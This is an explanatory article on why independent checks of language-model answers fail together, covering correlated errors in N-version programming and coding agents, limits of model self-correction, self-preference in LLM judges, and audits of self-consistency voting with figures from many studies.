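The formula comes from how averaging reduces random variation. If one vote has variance v, the average of k independent votes has variance v/k. If every pair of votes has correlation r, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r. Kish's number is how many independent votes would give an average with the same variance.

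| Correlation | 3 checkers | 9 checkers | 100 checkers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The ceiling is 1/r, however many checkers the panel has. The row for 0.4 is realistic for at least some panels, since Kohli measured an average of 0.39 among nine language models on one task.

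Kish's number can still overstate the value of a panel. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation between any two voters' errors is about 0.42, which gives a panel of nine about 2.1 effective votes, yet the panel was right slightly less often than a single voter. The formula describes how much an average varies, so it can't show whether the majority is wrong on a whole class of questions. No method of voting can help on questions that every member gets wrong, and the share of such questions is the panel's co-failure rate.

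### Why separately built checkers fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. To protect against programming mistakes, they sometimes have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions at once and compare the results, a method called N-version programming. If their two programs disagreed, the Airbus A310's flap control system disconnected itself and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red. But neither system would react if both of its programs made the same mistake.

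Many engineers assumed that teams who never spoke to each other would write programs that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They imagined a large population of programmers and wrote θ(x) for the share of them whose programs would fail on an input x. It serves as a measure of how hard that input is. If two programmers are drawn from the population at random, with no contact whatever, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs will meet, the chance of a joint failure is

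E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term is the product that independence would give, and the variance can't be negative. So joint failures are more common than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other.

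In the voting example, the hardness of a question was 5% for ordinary questions and 65% for misleading ones. The variance of hardness across questions is 0.0675. Dividing it by 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of a single voter's errors, gives the correlation of 0.42. This correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder than others.

The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe a case with five possible inputs, one of which arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When the first program fails, the input is probably one of the hard ones, and the second program fails on it 64%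 of the time, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. This happens when more than half of the population of programs would fail on some inputs. In one of their examples, the vote was most reliable with seven programs. They had no data on real programs, so they invented the patterns of difficulty. They also doubted that a single correlation figure could describe how programs fail together, which is a good reason not to rely on Kish's formula alone.

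A year later, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* provided data. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities during earlier use, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

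Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that there would be about 127 such tests if failures were independent. The excess is about 100 standard deviations. At least three programs failed together on 704 tests, and eight did on two tests.

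Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so the shared mistakes did not come from one university's teaching. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either. One fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. The overlap was as large as it could be, which is the upper Fréchet bound. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

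The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several of the common faults. The result also held when AI agents wrote the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents running 23 different models and tested the 48 programs that passed the same kind of entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 such inputs were expected. The most common mistake again involved geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake appeared in programs written by models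 from different developers and in all three programming languages.

Additional programs can still improve reliability when errors are shared. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority result, the combinations were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. In the repetition with coding agents, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, some combinations of three in the original experiment were less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average gain doesn't guarantee that any particular combination will be more reliable than a single program.

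The comparison with language models is also limited, because two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong results, and comparing those results would reveal that something is wrong. When two checkers that answer only yes or no are both wrong about a false claim, they both say yes, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

Littlewood and colleagues also describe a way to reduce joint failures, based on Littlewood's earlier work with Douglas Miller. If two teams use different methods, each method has its own pattern of hard inputs. The chance of a joint failure is then the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance between the patterns, and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In principle, a pair could fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided each method was strong where the other was weak. The covariance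 was positive in Knight and Leveson's data, and the only negative case Littlewood and colleagues mention is contrived. Still, the idea explains why changing the method can help more than adding another checker of the same kind. A model recalling a treaty's date is likely to struggle with obscure treaties, while a program searching the treaty's text for the date will struggle with bad scans, and scan quality has little to do with how famous the treaty is.

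### Whether rereading can bring new evidence

When a model checks its own answer, the check may have no separate source of information, because the treaty can affect both the answer and the verdict only through the same weights and conversation. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on data can increase the information they contain about their source. Information means how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So what the model writes on rereading its answer can't contain more information about the treaty than the weights and conversation already did.

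Brilliant turns this into a limit on self-checking. Let T be whether the answer is correct, G the answer itself and S the score that the checker gives it. Let Z stand for a blind spot that the model has both when answering and when checking, such as a kind of question on which it regularly goes wrong. The central assumption is that, for someone who already knew the answer and the blind spot, the score would reveal nothing more about correctness. It follows that

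I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where I(T; S | G) is the information that the score gives about correctness to someone who has seen the answer. The proof is short. Knowing both the score and the blind spot is at least as informative as knowing the score alone, and by assumption the score adds nothing once the blind spot is known. If the blind spot is itself uninformative about whether this answer is correct, the score is worthless.

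The same limit holds for any number of repeated critiques. Brilliant concludes that many critiques provide no more information than one, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. If a single critique is partly random, several together can come closer to the limit, though not past it, just as asking about the Jay Treaty 200 times measures the model's habit more precisely than asking once. Treating each critique as fresh evidence is dangerous. With the checker from the middle row of the first table, whose yes has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, a user who counted ten approvals as independent would be about 96% confident. If the ten are one judgment repeated, the correct figure is still 83%.

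The best reply to this argument is that the inequality ignores the computation needed to draw conclusions from information. Suppose a model states that 8,051 is prime. The digits already determine whether it is, so in the theorem's sense there is nothing left to learn. But a model that answered quickly may not have worked it out. If it then tries dividing by one prime after another, it will find that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The check exposes the error without new evidence about the world, using only what the model already had. Brilliant's central assumption is false for such a check, since the result of the division depends on whether the claim is correct.

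Brilliant accepts that the limit is conditional and recommends checking with the same model in a new conversation, where the reasoning that led to the error is absent. He cites experiments by Tsui in which models often missed errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from someone else. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

Asking again can help when a claim's truth follows from what the model already has, because the model can do more computation. The clearest cases are arithmetic and checking a summary against a document in the conversation. For the date of a treaty, more computation can help only if the wrong date conflicts with something else the model has learned.

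Gorbett and colleagues show exactly which shared errors one kind of check can catch. They give two models pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, and an observer can detect it without knowing any arithmetic. In their illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, they reject the true claim, and an observer can't tell their answers from confident, correct ones.

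Further analysis of the same verdicts would not prove those 4 wrong. If the other claim in the pair were the true one, the models could give exactly the same verdicts and be right. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need either the correct answers or some assumption about how the models make mistakes. The problem is worst with the checkers that seem most dependable. Checkers trained to answer such pairs consistently rarely contradict themselves, so almost all the errors they share are ones that the verdicts alone can't reveal.

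## Experiments in which a model rechecks its own answer

Several papers in 2023 reported that language models scored higher on tests after reviewing and revising their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments and found that the models had been getting help from the answer key.

Researchers ask the model a question, ask it to review its answer for problems, and then ask the question again with the review in the conversation. They can repeat the last two steps. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under that rule, even guessing at random after each wrong answer would raise the score on a multiple-choice test. Huang and colleagues reproduced the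 gains with the key and then removed it, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised once without it | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
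| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions fell by half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another option. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 64% to between 24% and 38% on the same questions after one round of rechecking, depending on the wording of the request. Given these results, a retraction in the Jay Treaty example would be weak evidence about the date.

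Another apparent gain, in a writing task, occurred because the request for a review described the task more fully than the original question did. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the original question, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

### When a second look raises the score

Even a fairly good reviewer can lower a model's accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

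change in accuracy = (1 − a) r − a h

When rechecking its answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by about one percentage point, because it had started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. On school arithmetic, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers, but it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at 17%. To break even, a model that is right 95% of the time has to correct its wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones.

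Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) concludes that in models of up to 12 billion parameters, most apparent self-correction is a repair of format, as when the second reply puts the answer in a form that the scoring program can read. This may explain some of the gains, including that of Llama-3.1-8B, which is in that size range and had a suspiciously low starting score of 17% on school arithmetic.

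Newer models do better than those of 2023, at least where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logical formulas and asked for values that would make each formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only takes substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% correct to 94% after rechecking its answers, and none of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than about 2% of the formulas. The Gemini Pro model, the strongest tested, rose from 97% to 100%.

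The same second look helped much less on expert-level multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. It was right both times on 2.5% of the questions, went from right to wrong on 8.5%, and went from wrong to right on 11%. That looks more like answering from scratch than correcting mistakes. Gemini Pro gained only about one point on these questions. Stav and colleagues think that a strong model may already have corrected itself while reasoning towards its first answer, leaving less for a second look to correct.

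In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models reviewed their solutions without extended reasoning and made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. The paper's explanation is that checking a solution in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing one, so a model that can't solve a problem can't reliably review its solution.

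### Missing knowledge

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, because the conversation anchors it to what it has already written, or because it favours text that resembles its own. A change in accuracy doesn't show which of these is the cause, and a user needs to know the cause to decide whether to open a new conversation.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models on five collections of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or on which side a lesion lies. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. They accepted their right answers only a little more often, and the averages across the collections imply a likelihood ratio of about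 1.15. If a model's answers were right 80% of the time, a yes from such a checker would raise the user's confidence to about 82%.

This high false acceptance rate could mean that the models were lenient and approved most wrong answers, whoever wrote them. Some models might also make unusually plausible mistakes, which every checker tends to approve. To test whether the models also favoured their own errors, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, always in a new conversation and without being told which model had written each answer. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

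The design amounts to a grid with a row for each checker and a column for each author. A lenient checker has a higher acceptance rate across its whole row, and an author that makes plausible mistakes has a higher rate down its whole column. If a model favours its own errors, the rate rises in the one cell where it is both checker and author. Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates all three effects at once and allows for differences between questions and collections. They report the excess in that cell as an odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of acceptance are when the error is the checker's own.

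| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

Every model in the grid accepts its own wrong answers more often than comparable wrong answers from other models. If a checker accepted half of the other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted 70% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 would mean it accepted 90%.

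The models could favour their own wrong answers without recognising them as their own. A model that mistakes a shadow for a tumour when answering will probably make the same mistake when checking, and so agree with whoever said "tumour". Judging the same way both times would also lead it to favour its own right answers, and Jin and colleagues found this in a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models favoured their wrong answers about 7 points more strongly than their right ones, but the difference came from three of the six models, so it is less certain than the odds ratios.

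The best evidence that the models lacked the necessary knowledge comes from another experiment. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same models answer those questions again in new conversations. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and about 76% repeated the earlier error or were compatible with it. The first answers could not have anchored the models, because the new conversations did not include them.

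For this kind of error, the model needs information that settles the question. In a small test with 40 images, the checkers judged claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. They were right 48% of the time. This rose to 57% when they also had the coordinate that answered the question, but was 44% when they had the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

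Changing the method of checking also helped. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question again from scratch and turned any disagreement with the first answer into a narrow question about the image. The model answered that question in another new conversation without seeing either answer, and the first answer was accepted only if the observation supported it. The average false acceptance rate fell to about 40%, but the procedure also rejected more right answers, so the likelihood ratio of a yes rose only to about 1.6.

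When the model repeated ordinary self-checks for five rounds, revising its answers based on its own verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the collection, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model had approved them.

These figures probably overstate the problem for other uses. The models are far smaller than the leading ones, and in a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. All six models in the grid are also similar in size, so it can't show how the favour would change with a larger model.

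### Anchoring on the conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the conversation by keeping the model and the answer the same and changing only where the answer appeared. A model wrote patches for real software problems and rated out of ten how likely each was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked.

In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In a second condition, it appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

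Khullar and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 100 |
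|---|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
| In the model's own earlier reply | 0.92 | 8 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 11 |

The loss came mainly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches. Since the code was the same, the model evidently could tell good patches from bad ones, but it did so less well when the conversation presented the patch as its own work. Directly telling the model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correctness ratings, so the scores are better evidence of the effect than of how well either model reviews code.

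The patch's position in the conversation didn't matter by itself. When a model rated patches written by another model, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as the rater's own earlier replies. So a developer who tests a self-checking system on code it didn't write could conclude that it works almost perfectly, then find in use that it misses more mistakes in its own code.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a larger effect using inserted errors. He placed the same error either in the user's message, for the model to answer, or at the start of the model's own reply, for the model to continue. In his simplest illustration, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but did not correct the same statement in its own reply. The experiment itself used 286 very easy questions, 1,313 school arithmetic solutions and 448 solutions containing real mistakes by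 language models.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error it must correct is its own rather than a user's. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Among closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

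The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, because they corrected the same errors when they appeared in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Tsui traces the failure to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show someone noticing and correcting a mistake. When he trained one model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many examples of this kind, had a small blind spot or none.

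The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted and that the models could usually recognise, so it doesn't show that a new conversation would fix two-thirds of a model's own mistakes. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and not corrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only between 4.3% and 10.8%. This is close to the 8.3% of wrong answers that Jin and colleagues' models corrected when they started again without seeing the first answer. The tasks and models were very different, so the match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that a new conversation would not fix most of the errors a model leaves in its answers.

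Studies also disagree somewhat about how severe the blind spot is. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that every model tested could recover to some extent, including those without special training in reasoning. All but one still scored noticeably lower than without the errors. Tsui's design also has a limitation, because the model continues its own reply in one condition and starts a new reply in the other. Asking "Is that correct?" also makes the model start a new reply, so Khullar and colleagues' second condition is closer to what most users do.

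A more practical test found a much smaller benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, which was reliably worse than a review in a new session. Even the new-session reviews found only 27% of the planted errors. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of results after failing to confirm that it was unedited model output.

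Rechecking in a new conversation keeps the model's first answer from influencing the second, provided the user doesn't include that answer or its reasoning. But if the model lacks the knowledge it would need to answer correctly, a new conversation doesn't supply it.

### Preference for familiar text

Models that act as judges often favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define self-preference as rating one's own output above other texts that human readers consider equally good. They found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

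However, a model may not need to recognise its own answers to favour them. According to Khullar and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues traced this preference in 2024 to familiarity. A model tends to answer in words to which it assigns high probability, so if it also gives higher marks to probable text, it will favour its own answers. Starting a new conversation or hiding the author's name can't remove this preference, because the text and the weights stay the same. Khullar and colleagues' main result must have another cause, since the model rated the same text in all three conditions.

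A strong model might prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could establish which answer was right. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told who had written which. The researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

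The objection was largely correct. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right about 97% of the time. The figure was about 95% for the strongest Llama model, and between 81% and 89% for both models on the other subjects.

Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B judged between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally did this at a higher rate than weaker ones, although they made fewer errors overall.

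Both results can hold for the same judge. Suppose it compares 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer is right, and its own answer is right in 960 of them. If it chooses its own answer in 950 of those 960 pairs and in 34 of the other 40, then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it misses 85% of its errors. The first figure matters for ranking models by quality, and the second for catching this model's mistakes.

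A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing or because it finds any well-written wrong answer convincing, rather than because it favours its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, authorship didn't explain its choice. After this correction, about half of the self-preference results in the paper's repeats of four earlier studies lost statistical significance.

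On a set of reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer 30% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. On a test of general helpfulness, the preference shrank but did not disappear for several larger models. Qwen2.5-32B favoured its own inferior answers 22% of the time, and about 12 percentage points of that remained after the correction. Much of the measured self-preference therefore came from difficulty in judging hard questions.

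A wrong answer gets through the check whether the judge favours it or fails to see what is wrong with it. However, Chen and colleagues found that both ordinary step-by-step reasoning before the verdict and the longer reasoning of specially trained models made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The relative improvement was greater in mathematics and programming than on factual questions, where even long reasoning may not supply a missing fact.

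## Audits of repeated sampling from one model

In self-consistency, the user asks a model the same question repeatedly and counts its answers, so the model doesn't have to judge its own work. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to raise scores on arithmetic and common-sense tests. They prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, sample several replies at random instead of always taking the most likely next token, and keep the most common final answer.

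One question used by Wang and colleagues asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM model chose the most likely token at each step, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two randomly sampled replies reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer even when the steps differ, while mistakes lead to different answers. With 40 replies per question, PaLM's score on school arithmetic rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

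In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also suggested treating the majority's share as an "uncertainty estimate", because larger majorities were more often right on that arithmetic test. Developers have since used this share to decide when to stop sampling, when to withhold an answer and when to pass a question to a bigger model. Voting is worthwhile if the winning answer is right more often than a single reply, but the majority's share is useful as a measure of confidence only if it is larger when the majority is right than when it is wrong.

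### Random slips and stable errors

Suppose a user asks a model the same question three times and takes the most common answer, breaking ties at random. The table gives the chance that this answer is right.

| How the model answers | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise one of 12 equally likely wrong answers | 40% | 65% | 99% |
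| Right 30% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 30% | 16% | 2% |

On the first two questions, the errors are random, and repeated sampling averages them out. This works even on the second question, where most replies are wrong, because the wrong replies rarely match. On the third question, the error is stable, such as the wrong year for the Jay Treaty, so extra samples only make the wrong answer more likely to be the most common reply. In a large sample, the most common answer makes up about 70% of replies on both the first and third questions.

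If a test had equal numbers of the first and third kinds of question, the average score would stay at 50% however many samples the user drew. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found something close to this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With 64 samples per question, voting raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on many. Both models are small, and Llama's starting score was barely better than guessing.

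### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Counting matches is easy when the answers are letters or numbers. For answers in sentences, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method that the Scientific American article described. They draw ten answers to a question. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group only if each implies the other in the context of the question. In the simpler version of the method, P(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the semantic entropy is

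SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

summed over the groups. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same, about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and about 2.3 if all ten differ. Asked what the drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model may sometimes name the correct variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. High entropy would warn the user about that question. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so overstated the model's uncertainty.

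Across 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, the errors that come from the randomness of generation. They exclude consistent errors, which they argue have different causes and need separate treatment. The method can't catch consistent errors because its formula gives ten copies of a wrong answer an entropy of 0, the same as ten copies of a right one.

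Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the excluded errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's first, wrong answer. On these errors the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. That drop follows almost directly from the definition, which selects errors with no variation to detect. Less predictably, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern holds more widely, then as models improve, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

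### An audit with 265,000 samples

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested the share of samples that gave the majority answer as a measure of confidence. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the samples from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. Each person compared two set-ups: the smallest model (nano) with the middle one (mini), mini with and without a request to reason step by step, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 answers per question in each set-up, for 265,000 in all. Half of the questions came from GPQA Diamond and half from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

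For each set of 50 samples, Ding calculated agreement (the share that gave the most common answer) and noted whether that answer was right. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of set-up and test, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was weakest for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, even though that model had the highest agreement.

| Set-up, on GPQA Diamond | Majority answer right | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right in those sets |
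|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of its sets and was wrong in 48% of those. Seeing that level of agreement would raise a user's confidence that the answer is right by only four points, from 48% to 52%. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, it would raise confidence by 14 points. If high agreement counts as a yes, these figures give likelihood ratios of about 1.2 and 1.9. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but does not test this.

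Several people had sampled the same questions, so Ding could check whether the confident errors came from one person's prompt or one batch of samples. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked on 28% of the GPQA questions it was given, and for at least one person on 50%. On two questions whose answer was B, every person got a unanimous C, across different models. On average only 2.5 people sampled each question in a given set-up, so "everyone" often means two or three people. Some of the questions also seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so the model's stable answers to them may not be errors.

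Agreement on a letter can also reflect the letter's position. Ding gave mini and GPT-4.1 48 of the questions in their original order and in two random orders. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Mini chose the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose D too rarely, regardless of which option was there. The drops in accuracy are uncertain with so few questions, but some of the agreement evidently came from an option's position in the list. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy way to remove that part.

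Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models from Anthropic, sampling each model ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten samples on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong 36% of the time. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers and was slightly more accurate overall. The pattern resembles GPT-4.1's, though Ding could not control the sampling randomness.

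The 48% figure should not be applied to other models or easier questions. GPQA's wrong options are meant to be plausible, and GPT-4.1 got about half the questions wrong to begin with. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding later repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 with recorded versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more (89% against 82% on average), with the same accuracy of 48%, so the overconfidence is probably real. The study did not include models trained to reason at length, which most people now use for hard questions.

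### Why wrong answers agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's published data to test how much of the agreement on wrong answers a fixed preference could explain. For each question, they estimated how often the model chose each wrong answer, using only the other people's samples. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on the AIME. It reproduced nearly all of the agreement in five newer open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

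So the samples can be statistically independent and still fail as corroboration, because they all come from the same weights, which on some questions favour a particular wrong answer. The simulation doesn't show where that preference came from. It is also unclear why Ding's AIME data left more unexplained. One possible reason is that the prompts varied, whereas the newer models all ran under a single fixed procedure.

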